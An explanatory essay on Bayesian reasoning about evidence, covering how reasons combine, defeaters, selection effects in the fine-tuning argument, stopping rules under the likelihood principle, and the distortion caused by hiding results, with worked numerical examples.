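The calculation is easiest when E and F are conditionally independent, meaning that if we assume either hypothesis, learning E doesn't change the probability of F. The ratio for F given E is then the same as the ratio for F alone, so we can multiply the separate ratios and add the weights.

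Two observations can be conditionally independent even though one makes the other more probable. A patient from the group in which one person in five has the disease has a probability of about 0.21 of testing positive on Royall's test. After one positive result, the probability of a second rises to about 0.88, because the patient is now probably ill. If the test's errors are random, the results are still independent given whether the patient is ill, and two positives favour disease by a factor of 47.5 × 47.5, or about 2,256. But if healthy people test positive only when they carry a harmless antibody that triggers the test every time, a healthy patient who has tested positive once will do so again, and the second result adds nothing to the first.

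### Two weaker reasons against a stronger one

Nair gives an example in which someone wonders what colour a bird's feathers are. A friend remembers from a textbook that they are black, but the person remembers from a documentary and a travel guide that they are white. Suppose that black and white start with even odds, that the textbook favours black by a factor of 20, and that the documentary and the guide favour white by factors of 5 and 8. The textbook outweighs the documentary alone or the guide alone. But if all three sources are independent on each hypothesis, the odds of black to white are 20 / (5 × 8) = 1/2, so white is twice as probable as black.

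Now suppose the guide's writer copied the colour from the documentary. The guide would then give the same colour as the documentary whether or not that colour was right. The ratio for the guide, given the documentary, is therefore 1, and the odds are 20 / 5, or 4 to 1 in favour of black.

Even a modest chance of copying makes a large difference. Suppose an independent guide would report white with probability 0.8 if the feathers are white and 0.1 if they are black, and there is a one in five chance that the author copied. Given the documentary, the probability that the guide reports white is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.84, if the feathers are white, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28, if they are black. The guide's ratio falls from 8 to 3, and the evidence as a whole favours black by 4 to 3.

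### Reasons that don't add up

In another of Nair's examples, John and Bill dislike each other and are rarely in the same place. We wonder whether exactly one of them will come to a party. Learning that John will come is a reason to think that exactly one will, and so is learning that Bill will come, but the two facts together prove that this is false.

Suppose the probability is 0.24 that only John comes, 0.24 that only Bill does, 0.02 that both do and 0.50 that neither does. John's coming has a probability of 0.5 if exactly one of them comes and 0.02 / 0.52, or about 0.038, otherwise. It therefore favours "exactly one" over its negation by a factor of 13, and so does Bill's coming. But given that John is coming, Bill's coming has a probability of 0 if exactly one of them comes, so the second ratio is then 0, not 13. Multiplying the two factors of 13 would wrongly make "exactly one" over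 99 per cent probable.

Kearns describes a more ordinary case in which the strengths of reasons don't add. The fact that John is in pain is a reason to give him painkillers, and so is the fact that he is in severe pain, but the two together are no stronger than the second alone. The chain rule gives the same result for evidence. If one fact entails another, then once we know the first, the second has a probability of 1 under either hypothesis, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

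Nair uses such cases to ask what, on any theory of reasons, justifies measuring the strength of reasons with numbers and what determines whether reasons add up. A theory that reduces reasons for belief to rational degrees of confidence can answer both questions. Bayesians start from principles about being more confident of one thing than of another, and argue that rational confidence has the structure of a probability function. The chain rule then gives the combined strength of the reasons in every case, including when they aren't independent.

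Some philosophers think that reasons can't be reduced to anything else. Nair shows that these philosophers can use the same mathematics by defining probabilities in terms of reasons. The definition rests on nine axioms about how strongly one proposition supports another, all stated without using probability. One axiom is that, apart from some trivial cases, if H entails E, then E is a reason to believe H. Nair proves that any weights that satisfy the axioms determine a probability function, and that each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio calculated from that function. So people who take reasons as basic can also explain when reasons add up. They still have to justify the proof's assumption that reasons have numerical strengths.

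Some of the axioms are hard to motivate without thinking of probabilities. In the earlier playing card example, learning that the card is a spade favours the ace of spades over its negation by 4.25. One of the axioms then implies that learning that the card is either not a spade or the ace of spades favours the ace by 4.25 / 3.25, or about 1.3. Counting cards confirms this, but hardly anyone would arrive at it by reflecting on reasons alone. Nair defends the axioms by arguing that reductionists can't object to them, because their own theory entails them. That is a good reply to reductionists, but it doesn't show that the axioms are plausible in their own right.

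Pollock rejects the accrual of reasons. He holds that two arguments for a conclusion justify it no more strongly than the better one does alone. On this view, the textbook would seem to outweigh any number of independent guides who reported white feathers, which is hard to believe. A defender could treat the agreement of several guides as a single new reason, but would then need a way to work out its strength, and the chain rule already provides one. Pollock also holds that an argument is no weaker than its weakest link. But if an argument has ten independent premises, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.35. So degrees of justification that follow Pollock's principle can't be probabilities.

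### Rebutting and undercutting

Pollock called evidence for the opposite conclusion a rebutting defeater, and evidence that breaks the link between a reason and its conclusion an undercutting defeater. In his example, an object looks red, but red light is shining on it. Pollock counts the light as an undercutting defeater because it is no reason to think that the object isn't red, but it is a reason to doubt that the object would look red only if it were red.

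Suppose a positive result on the disease test has raised a patient's probability of disease from 0.20 to 0.92. A better test, whose errors are independent of the first test's, then comes back negative, with a likelihood ratio of 200 in favour of health. The negative result is a rebutting defeater. The positive result still favours disease by a ratio of 47.5, but the two results together favour health by about 4.2, and the probability of disease falls to about 0.06.

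Suppose instead that a technician finds that the first machine prints "positive" for everyone. The result then had a probability of 1 whether or not the patient was ill, so the ratio drops from 47.5 to 1 and the probability of disease returns to 0.20. This undercutting defeater only removes the increase that came from the positive result, whereas the rebutting defeater lowered the probability well below 0.20.

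After a positive result, learning that the machine is faulty lowers the probability of disease, even though faulty machines are no more common among healthy patients than among sick ones. The chain rule explains why. Suppose one machine in a thousand has the fault, and the test's overall rates of 0.95 and 0.02 already allow for this. Among healthy patients with positive results, 0.001 / 0.02, or 5 per cent, got them from a faulty machine. Among sick patients with positive results, only about 0.1 per cent did. Learning of the fault therefore favours health by a factor of 47.5, which exactly cancels the factor of 47.5 by which the positive result favoured disease.

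Even the suspicion of a fault can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose a working machine prints "positive" with probability 0.95 for a sick patient and 0.02 for a healthy one, but there is one chance in ten that this machine prints "positive" for everyone. The probability of a positive result is then 0.955 for a sick patient and 0.118 for a healthy one, so the ratio falls from 47.5 to about 8. Pollock similarly argues that a defeater too weak to defeat an inference outright can still weaken its conclusion.

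These examples suggest definitions in terms of probability. D rebuts H if D on its own lowers the probability of H. D undercuts E as a reason for H if E supports H less strongly given D than without it. An undercutting defeater therefore need not lower the final probability of H. If the technician reports the fault and also mentions that the patient's brother has the disease, which runs in families, the patient may be as likely to be ill as before, even though the positive result is no longer evidence of illness. The definitions also fit the party example, where Bill's coming is a reason to think that exactly one of the two will come until we learn that John is coming too.

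The definition of undercutting depends on how we measure support. By the likelihood ratio, the negative result from the better test leaves the positive result as strong as it was. By the difference measure, without the negative result, the positive result adds 0.72 to the probability of disease, but with it only about 0.05, so an independent negative result would count as an undercutting defeater. The likelihood ratio seems better for this purpose, because the negative result gives us no reason to distrust the first machine.

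Even so, the ratio may not capture everything that matters. A falling barometer is a reason to expect rain. If a weather station then reports the air pressure, the barometer reading adds nothing, so its ratio is 1, as it was for the faulty machine. But the report may show that the barometer was working perfectly. The two cases differ in what caused the readings, yet the ratio is the same in both.

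### Defeaters without likelihoods

A court can reason about defeaters without estimating likelihoods. *On direct and indirect probabilistic reasoning in legal proof* (Prakken, 2014) describes a simple form of argument from testimony: a witness who was in a position to know says that something happened, so presumably it did. Evidence that the witness was insincere, or that their memory or senses failed, undercuts the argument. If there is no information about any of these, the argument stands.

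This is often easier for a judge than estimating how probable the testimony would be if it were false, but it can hide the importance of priors. Prakken mentions a well-known example in which 85 of a town's 100 taxis are blue and 15 are green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says that a taxi was green. The probability that it was green is only 0.41, even though nothing is wrong with the witness.

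Rules about what is usually true can also conflict. In another example Prakken discusses, Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Whether his party rebuts the conclusion that his religion supports depends on how common pacifism is. Suppose 20 per cent of Republicans are pacifists. If 30 per cent of the whole population are, being a Republican is evidence against pacifism. If only 10 per cent are, it is evidence *for* pacifism, even though most Republicans aren't pacifists.

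### Can a belief from experience be undercut?

In the faulty machine example, the evidence was a statement about a printout, and we could ask how probable that statement was if the machine was faulty. Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that the standard Bayesian rules for revising beliefs fail when someone learns a fact directly from an experience that may be misleading.

Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, explains the puzzle with a story. A father on his way home doesn't know whether his daughter's new bike is green, or whether a colleague was joking about having slipped him a drug that distorts colour vision. At this stage the two questions are independent. Then he sees the bike, it looks green, and he becomes confident that it is. If he then learned that he had taken the drug, he should become less confident.

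The usual rule, conditionalization, is to replace the old probability of each proposition with its old probability given what one has learned. Richard Jeffrey extended the rule to experiences that leave a person less than certain of a proposition B:

P_new(A) = P_old(A|B) × P_new(B) + P_old(A|not-B) × P_new(not-B)

Jeffrey's rule changes the probability of B but not the probability of anything else *given* B. So if the drug and the bike's colour were independent before the father updated on the colour, they remain independent afterwards, and learning about the drug can't make him less confident that the bike is green.

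Suppose he starts with a probability of 1/3 that the bike is green and 0.1 that he has taken the drug. Without the drug, a green bike looks green to him with probability 0.98, and a bike of another colour looks green with probability 0.01. With the drug, any bike looks green to him with probability 1/3. The table compares two ways of updating.

| | Green, no drug | Green, drug | Not green, no drug | Not green, drug |
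|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before he sees the bike | 0.300 | 0.033 | 0.600 | 0.067 |
| After updating on "the bike is green" | 0.824 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| After updating on "the bike looks green" | 0.882 | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.067 |

Both ways give a probability of about 0.92 that the bike is green and 0.1 that he has taken the drug. But if he then learns that he did take it, the probability of a green bike stays at 0.92 in the second row, while in the third it correctly returns to 1/3.

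Miller objects that the obvious solution, updating on how the bike looks, works only if beliefs about how things look can't themselves be undercut. If they can, the same problem arises for them. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to a set of alternatives that plainly doesn't meet its conditions, and that the rule allows for later defeaters when applied to a suitable set. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, accepts that the existing rules don't cover such evidence and proposes a more general one, with conditionalization as a special case.

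Miller answers that no updating rule covers the whole of learning from experience. An experience first changes a person's confidence in several propositions directly, and the person then uses the rule to update other beliefs. That first change need not preserve independence, so the father's experience could take him straight from the first row of the table to the third. This makes undercutting consistent with Jeffrey's rule, but the rule doesn't explain why he should end up with the third row and not the second. To settle that, he needs a view about how reliable his eyes are with and without the drug.

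### The fallacy of understated evidence

Describing the evidence too vaguely can also lead to mistakes. Draper (2008), in *Collins’ Case for Cosmic Design*, uses the term "the fallacy of understated evidence" for supporting a hypothesis with a general fact about a topic while leaving out a more specific known fact that doesn't support it. His example is a prosecutor who tells the jury that the defendant bought a knife a few days before the stabbing but doesn't mention that it was a butter knife.

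Suppose the probability of buying a knife that week is 0.4 if the defendant is guilty and 0.1 if not, which favours guilt by a factor of 4. Given that the defendant bought a knife, the probability that it was a butter knife is 0.1 if the defendant is guilty and 0.5 if not, which favours innocence by a factor of 5. By the chain rule, the likelihood ratio for both facts together is 4/5, or 0.8, so the purchase is slight evidence of innocence overall.

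Draper uses the idea against Collins's argument from fine-tuning. He grants for the sake of argument that intelligent life is much more probable on theism than on naturalism with a single universe. But the only intelligent life we have found is human. Draper argues that an all-powerful God could have made far more impressive beings than us, who are selfish, short-lived and ignorant about morality and religion. If unguided nature produced intelligent life at all, we should expect it to be relatively unimpressive. He thinks Collins has not shown that this evidence for naturalism is too weak to cancel the evidence for theism.

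Collins answers that God may have created other kinds of beings as well, and that vulnerable creatures like us make certain goods possible, such as courage and the power to affect each other's lives. But Collins concedes that this answer raises a more serious problem of understated evidence. Vulnerable creatures in a world governed by natural laws will almost certainly suffer, so we can't assess the fine-tuning argument separately from the problem of evil, as Collins had previously assumed we could. Collins still thinks that fine-tuning and evil together favour theism over a single universe without God, unless we have good reason to think that evil is very improbable on theism.

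Draper later defined the fallacy slightly differently. According to The Secular Frontier's *Paul Draper, the Fallacy of Understated Evidence, Theism, and Naturalism* (2011), a theist commits it by citing a general fact that favours theism while ignoring more specific facts that, *given* the general one, favour naturalism. For example, consciousness may favour theism, but given consciousness, its dependence on the brain may favour naturalism. Similarly, some people have experiences that seem to be of God, but many never do, and most who do were already believers or knew a theistic religion well.

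An argument can commit the fallacy in this later sense and still be right about which hypothesis the evidence favours. If the general fact favours theism by a factor of 4 and the specific one favours naturalism by a factor of 2, together they favour theism by a factor of 2, so the theist has only exaggerated the strength of the evidence. A critic who produces a specific fact on the other side has therefore shown that the argument is incomplete, but must also compare the sizes of the two ratios to show that it fails.

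### Using all the evidence

Understating the evidence violates the requirement of total evidence, the rule that one should use all the relevant evidence one has when judging how probable a hypothesis is. Barrett and Sober (2020), in *The Requirement of Total Evidence*, call this rule a mainstay of Bayesian epistemology. Leaving out a fact is harmless if its likelihood ratio, given the rest of the evidence, is 1. For example, jurors can ignore the colour of the butter knife's handle, because a guilty buyer was as likely as an innocent one to choose it.

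Epstein (2016), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*, argues that we should reject the requirement of total evidence. Epstein discusses a different fine-tuning argument, on which life in our universe is evidence that there are many universes. Suppose each universe has one chance in a thousand of containing life. The probability that *some* universe contains life is 0.001 if there is one universe and about 0.63 if there are a thousand, a ratio of over 600 in favour of a thousand universes. But we know something more specific, that *this* universe contains life. Setting aside selection effects, the probability of that is 0.001 on both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1. The standard objection to the argument is therefore that it leaves out part of our evidence.

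Epstein would replace the requirement of total evidence with a "Predesignation Requirement", under which we should describe the outcome of a chance process only in terms that were available before we observed it. Nobody could have specified our universe in advance, so this requirement seems to permit the vaguer description, on which life favours many universes. Barrett and Sober argue that Epstein's analysis is flawed in the example of his that they find most interesting.

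Epstein's rule wouldn't help the prosecutor, whoever is right about universes. Anyone could have distinguished butter knives from other knives before the defendant went shopping, so the rule doesn't justify leaving out which kind of knife it was.

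## Does it matter how the observation was made or selected?

A complete statement of the evidence often has to include how it was obtained. The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem, named after a game show host. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host opens door 3, shows you a goat, and offers to let you switch to door 2.

Each door had a prior probability of 1/3, so whether to switch depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose the host knows where the car is and always opens a door that you didn't pick and that hides a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open door 2 or door 3, and if he chooses at random, the probability that he opens door 3 is 1/2. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 to 1 in favour of door 2, and switching wins two times in three.

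Now suppose the host has no idea where the car is and opens door 2 or door 3 at random. The probability that he opens door 3 and reveals a goat is 1/2 if the car is behind door 2, and also 1/2 if it is behind door 1. The ratio is 1, and you gain nothing by switching. You see the same goat in both cases, but the ignorant host might have revealed the car. Other procedures give other ratios:

| Host's procedure | Probability of what you saw if the car is behind door 2 | Probability if it is behind door 1 | Ratio for door 2 over door 1 |
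|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat, choosing at random when he can | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Opens door 2 or door 3 at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Always reveals a goat, and opens door 3 whenever he can | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always reveals a goat, and opens door 3 only when he must | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| Opens a door only if you have picked the car | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

A contestant who doesn't know the host's procedure has to average over the possible ones. If the host is equally likely to follow either of the first two, the contestant's observation has a probability of 0.75 if the car is behind door 2 and 0.5 if it is behind door 1, a ratio of 1.5.

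### Eddington's net

In 1939 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington described a similar problem about fishing. Suppose 90 per cent of the fish in a pond are large on one hypothesis, and 10 per cent on another. Someone lowers a net and brings up a large fish. If the net could have caught any fish, the catch favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 9. But if the holes are too big to hold small fish, and the net was certain to catch something, then it was certain to catch a large fish on either hypothesis, so the ratio is 1.

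It matters whether the fisherman was certain to catch something. Suppose instead that each throw surrounds one fish at random, and that a small fish slips out and leaves the net empty. The probability of landing a large fish on the first throw is then 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.1 on the second, so the ratio is 9 again, even though the net could never have landed a small fish. The ratio falls to 1 if the fisherman throws until he catches something and doesn't tell us how many throws he needed.

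Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, asks how a likelihood argument should use such information about the process of observation. Let I be that information. One natural answer, which Kotzen calls LP* and rejects, is to assume I on both sides of the comparison, so that E favours H1 over H2 if and only if:

P(E|H1 & I) > P(E|H2 & I)

Kotzen's own proposal, LP**, treats I as one more piece of evidence. On this principle, the fact that someone obtained E through a process described by I favours H1 over H2 if and only if:

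P(E & I|H1) > P(E & I|H2)

By the chain rule, P(E & I|H) is P(I|H) × P(E|H & I). So the two principles differ only in the factor P(I|H), and they agree whenever both hypotheses make I equally probable. This condition holds in the original net example, since the pond had no effect on which net the fisherman used.

To distinguish LP* from LP**, Kotzen adds a research assistant who knows what is in the pond and wants the catch to come from the majority. The assistant tries to supply a net with large holes if most of the fish are large and one with small holes if most are small. Suppose he succeeds 95 per cent of the time. When the net has large holes, catching a large fish adds no further evidence, and LP* implies that we have no evidence about the pond. But being given that net favours the hypothesis that most of the fish are large by a factor of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, which LP** includes.

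LP* also requires us to decide which facts about the process belong in I. One such fact is that the process ended with a large fish, but if we include it in I, the catch has a probability of 1 on every hypothesis and can't be evidence for anything. LP** doesn't require this decision, because adding E to I makes no difference to the conjunction "E & I".

Jantzen (2014), in *Piecewise Versus Total Support*, argues that disputes about what to count as background disappear once we separate two questions about support. The chain rule suggests asking either what the fish adds once we know about the net, or what the fish and the net show together. Kotzen accepts that the fish adds nothing in the research assistant's case. But someone who wants to know what is in the pond needs the answer to the second question.

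### The fine-tuning argument

Which of these questions we ask matters a great deal in the argument from fine-tuning. Collins (1999), in *The Fine-Tuning Design Argument*, gives it two premises about likelihoods:

1. Fine-tuning is not improbable if God exists.
2. Fine-tuning is very improbable if there is only one universe and no God.

Fine-tuning here means that the constants of physics fall within the narrow ranges that life requires. In one of Collins's examples, stars like the sun could not exist if gravity were stronger or weaker by one part in 10⁴⁰. By the law of likelihood, which Collins later restricted, the premises imply that fine-tuning strongly favours theism over a single universe without God. He does not conclude that God probably exists, because other evidence might outweigh fine-tuning.

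Critics dispute both premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, one difficulty with the second is that if a constant could take any value, without limit, and we spread probability evenly over those values, any finite range gets a probability of zero. Life-friendly constants would then be just as improbable even if life could exist across a huge finite range. Sober disputes the first premise because he doubts that we can tell what a designer quite unlike a human being would do. Michael Rota replies that the argument would be strong even if the probability that a designer would produce a life-friendly universe were only one in a billion, because the probability without a designer is so much lower.

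Sober defends a different objection, which accepts both premises. We could not have observed a universe unfit for life, because we would not have existed in one, just as a fisherman whose net can hold only large fish could not have caught small ones. According to the objection, we must therefore include our existence in the background, as LP* seems to require. Given that we exist, the constants must permit life whether or not there is a God, so both likelihoods are 1 and fine-tuning favours neither hypothesis.

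The standard reply is John Leslie's story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed that he was dead, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Suppose 2,000 prisoners each face a firing squad. Half of the squads mean to miss and always do, and the other half shoot to kill but leave one prisoner in a thousand alive. Of the 1,001 survivors, 1,000 faced squads that meant to miss. Every survivor was bound to find himself alive, but he would be badly wrong to still think the two kinds of squad equally probable.

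Kotzen argues that LP* gives the wrong answer here because it takes the prisoner's survival as given on both hypotheses, although survival is far more probable if the marksmen meant to miss. On LP*, the prisoner's survival would also be evidence for a spectator but not for the prisoner, which Kotzen finds implausible. On LP**, both have the same evidence. Applied to fine-tuning, LP** compares how probable it was, with and without a designer, that we would exist *and* observe a life-friendly universe. If the two premises are true, that was much more probable with a designer, so Kotzen concludes that the objection fails. He leaves open whether the argument fails for some other reason.

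Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, also attributes the objection to a mistake about what belongs in the background. On his account, the selection effect is only the conditional fact that *if* we exist, the constants must be right. Assuming this conditional doesn't settle whether the constants are right, so the likelihoods can still differ.

The objectors' best answer is that the prisoner was alive before the marksmen fired, so he can take his earlier existence as background and still ask how probable his survival was. We can't do the same, because the constants don't change. If we assume that we existed at any time, we have already assumed that they permit life. According to a post in the Peaceful Science forum discussion *Does probability refute evolution?*, Sober still defends the objection in his later book *The Design Argument*.

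An example from Kotzen tests this answer. Suppose I learn that doctors put the fertilised egg I came from in a dish, and then either stored it carefully or threw it around the laboratory. My existence seems to be evidence that they were careful, although I didn't exist beforehand. The objectors could reply that the doctors existed then and could have seen the egg perish. But the chance that an egg survives rough treatment doesn't depend on whether anyone is there to see it perish. Similarly, a net that might have come up empty provides evidence about the pond even if nobody would have recorded an empty net.

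The objectors have a stronger case if they doubt that the likelihoods make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Bradley Monton's point that to judge how probable life was before taking its existence into account, we have to imagine someone unaware of their own existence. It is hard to say what such a person should expect. But this is a doubt about what probability to assign to life if there is no designer, and it would remain even if there were no selection effect.

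Roger White and John Roberts avoid the problem by treating the existence of life as background knowledge and using as evidence the fact that the laws of physics are "stringent", meaning that they permit life only for a narrow range of constants. Suppose that stringent and lax laws are equally probable with or without a designer. Suppose also that life has a probability of 0.5 under either kind of law if there is a designer, and that without one its probability is 0.5 under lax laws and 0.001 under stringent ones. Given that life exists, the probability that the laws are stringent is 0.5 if there is a designer and about 0.002 if there isn't, so stringency favours design by a factor of about 250. This calculation doesn't count our own existence as evidence, but it assumes that a designer would be as likely to choose stringent laws as lax ones. If a designer would choose stringent laws only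 one time in a hundred, the factor falls to about 5.

### The likelihood principle and the decision to stop

Scientists also affect what they observe by deciding when to stop collecting data. Livengood, in *Counting Experiments*, imagines a pollster who wants to know whether a candidate's support differs from 50 per cent. Of 50 voters polled, 19 support the candidate. The pollster may have planned to question 50 voters, or to continue until finding 19 supporters. For each plan, the table gives the p-value for the hypothesis of 50 per cent support and the likelihood ratio for 40 per cent support over 50 per cent.

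| Plan | Results at least as extreme | P-value | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 50 voters | 19 or fewer supporters | 0.0595 | 4.1 |
| Continue until there are 19 supporters | 50 or more voters needed | 0.0427 | 4.1 |

By the usual standard of 0.05, the result is significant on the second plan but not on the first. The likelihood ratio is the same on both. If p is the candidate's share of support, any particular sequence of 19 supporters and 31 others has probability p¹⁹ × (1 − p)³¹. The likelihood is this probability times the number of sequences that the plan allows. The second plan allows fewer because the last voter must be a supporter, so the likelihood is 50/19, or about 2.6, times as large on the first plan as on the second. That factor is the same for every value of p, so it cancels in any likelihood ratio.

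The two results are therefore equivalent under the likelihood principle, which treats results as the same evidence if their likelihoods are proportional across all the hypotheses. A researcher's plan for stopping is irrelevant as long as it only multiplies the likelihoods by the same factor for every hypothesis.

Two such results lead to the same posterior probabilities, but Steel (2007) points out in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle* that the Bayesian case for the principle also needs the premise that results with the same effect on the posterior confirm a hypothesis equally. Some measures of confirmation violate this premise. For instance, P(E|H) − P(E|not-H) would make the result 2.6 times as strong on the first plan. Steel argues that Bayesians should reject such measures.

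In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two assumptions that many statisticians already accepted. Suppose the pollster tosses a coin to choose between the two plans. The first assumption, conditionality, is that only the plan the pollster actually follows matters to the evidence. The second, sufficiency, implies that we can ignore any detail whose probability, given the rest of the data, is the same on every hypothesis. If we know only that 19 of 50 voters supported the candidate and that this completed the chosen plan, the probability that it was the first plan is 50/69, whatever the candidate's true support. We can therefore ignore which plan the coin selected, and the result has the same evidential force under both plans.

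Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, show how letting a scientist's intentions affect the evidence can seem strange. A scientist brings a statistician 100 measurements whose average is two standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 0.05 level. The statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result had not been significant, and the scientist says he would have taken another 100. A plan with two chances of success needs a stricter threshold, 2.18 standard errors, to keep the overall error rate at 5 per cent. The result is therefore not significant, and the scientist has to collect the other 100. If the average is then 2.2 standard errors from zero, its significance depends on whether the scientist would have continued had a grant application succeeded.

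Error statisticians accept these consequences. In *Statistical “reforms” without philosophy are blind* (2015), Mayo distinguishes three uses of probability: to measure how strongly data support a claim, how often a method errs in the long run, and how well a claim has been tested. On her view, a claim passes a good test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. The stopping plan affects that probability. If the true average is zero, a researcher who checks the data twice at the ordinary threshold has about an 8 per cent chance of a significant result. A researcher willing to continue indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually. Mayo objects that likelihood ratios do not reflect this effect of the stopping plan.

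Defenders of the likelihood principle can reply, in part, that the 1/k limit on how often a ratio misleads holds under any stopping plan, as long as the researcher names two specific hypotheses in advance. A researcher who samples until the average is three standard errors from zero will find a value that is favoured over zero by 90 to 1, but only by choosing that value afterwards. Berger and Wolpert recommend averaging over the alternatives instead. Suppose the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and the prior for nonzero values is a bell curve around zero with a variance of 10. If the researcher reaches three standard errors after 10,000 measurements, the average is only 0.03. This result is very improbable on most of the nonzero values, so it favours zero over the alternatives as a whole by about 3.5 to 1.

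This answer doesn't protect Bayesians who use a flat prior, which treats all values alike and gives zero no special plausibility. If a researcher keeps sampling until their usual 95 per cent interval excludes zero, it always eventually will, even when zero is the true value. Berger and Wolpert accept this, and say that anyone who finds zero especially plausible should use a different prior. Mayo could also reply that the 1/k limit is itself an error rate, so defenders of the principle are offering a kind of reassurance they consider irrelevant to what the data show.

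Leonard Savage credited George Barnard with another argument for ignoring stopping plans, which is that a plan is only an intention in the experimenter's head. Mayo replies that an experiment's sample size also reflects somebody's intentions. Livengood thinks this misses a difference, because the sample has a certain size whatever anyone intended. He imagines two collaborators who poll voters together. One plans to stop at 50 voters and the other at 19 supporters, and by coincidence the 50th voter is also the 19th supporter. It seems odd that the same answers should be significant for one collaborator and not for the other. Livengood suggests that a critic could reply that experiments are artefacts, like statues, whose existence depends partly on what their makers intend. The collaborators may then have performed two experiments, but it wouldn't follow that the two differ as evidence.

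Some facts about stopping still matter under the likelihood principle. In an example from Berger and Wolpert, a trial succeeds with a probability of either 0.49 or 0.51. Results arrive about once a second if the probability is 0.49 and about once an hour if it is 0.51, and the experimenter stops at the first result to arrive after a minute. If there are 60 results, it is crucial to know whether they took a minute or two and a half days. The arrival times are part of the data, much as the net was part of the evidence when the research assistant chose it.

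### Hiding results

Stopping early is very different from leaving results out of the report. Suppose a clinic repeats Royall's disease test on a patient until it gets a positive result, and the errors are independent from test to test. The first five results are negative and the sixth is positive. Each negative result favours health by a factor of 19.6, and the positive one favours disease by a factor of 47.5. Together they favour health by about 61,000 to 1. By the likelihood principle, the evidence would be the same if the clinic had planned six tests from the start. The clinic's determination to get a positive result does little harm, because it reports the negative results too.

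Now suppose the clinic reports only the positive result. A doctor who doesn't know about the other tests will calculate a ratio of 47.5 in favour of disease. But the doctor has learned only that the clinic *reported* a positive result, and a clinic that tests until it gets one will eventually report one for every patient, ill or healthy, so the correct ratio is 1. If the clinic runs at most ten tests, a healthy patient has about an 18 per cent chance of a positive report and an ill patient is almost certain to get one, so the ratio is about 5.5. An error statistician would also discount the report, because the chance of a false positive has risen from 2 per cent to 18 per cent, or to 100 per cent if the clinic sets no limit.

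Readers seldom know whether a researcher has hidden anything, so they have to allow for the possibility. If one clinic in ten repeats the test until it gets a positive result and reports only that, while the others test once and report whatever they find, a positive report favours disease by a factor of only about 8, as with the possibly faulty machine. So even someone who thinks stopping plans are irrelevant has a reason to want researchers to register studies in advance, because a public list makes failures harder to hide.

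Full disclosure removes this problem but not the whole disagreement. Berger and Wolpert describe an experiment with two treatments and a control group. The first treatment did not do significantly better than the control, even at the lenient 0.1 level, but it did at the 0.02 level once the experimenter merged the second treatment's patients with the control group. The experimenter then explained that nobody had expected the second treatment to work. Berger and Wolpert think doubt about merging the groups belongs in the prior probability that the second treatment is useless, and they find it strange to interpret data by guessing what the experimenter was thinking beforehand. An error statistician cares whether the experimenter would have tried another grouping if this one had failed, because each extra attempt raises the chance of a significant result from a treatment that does nothing.
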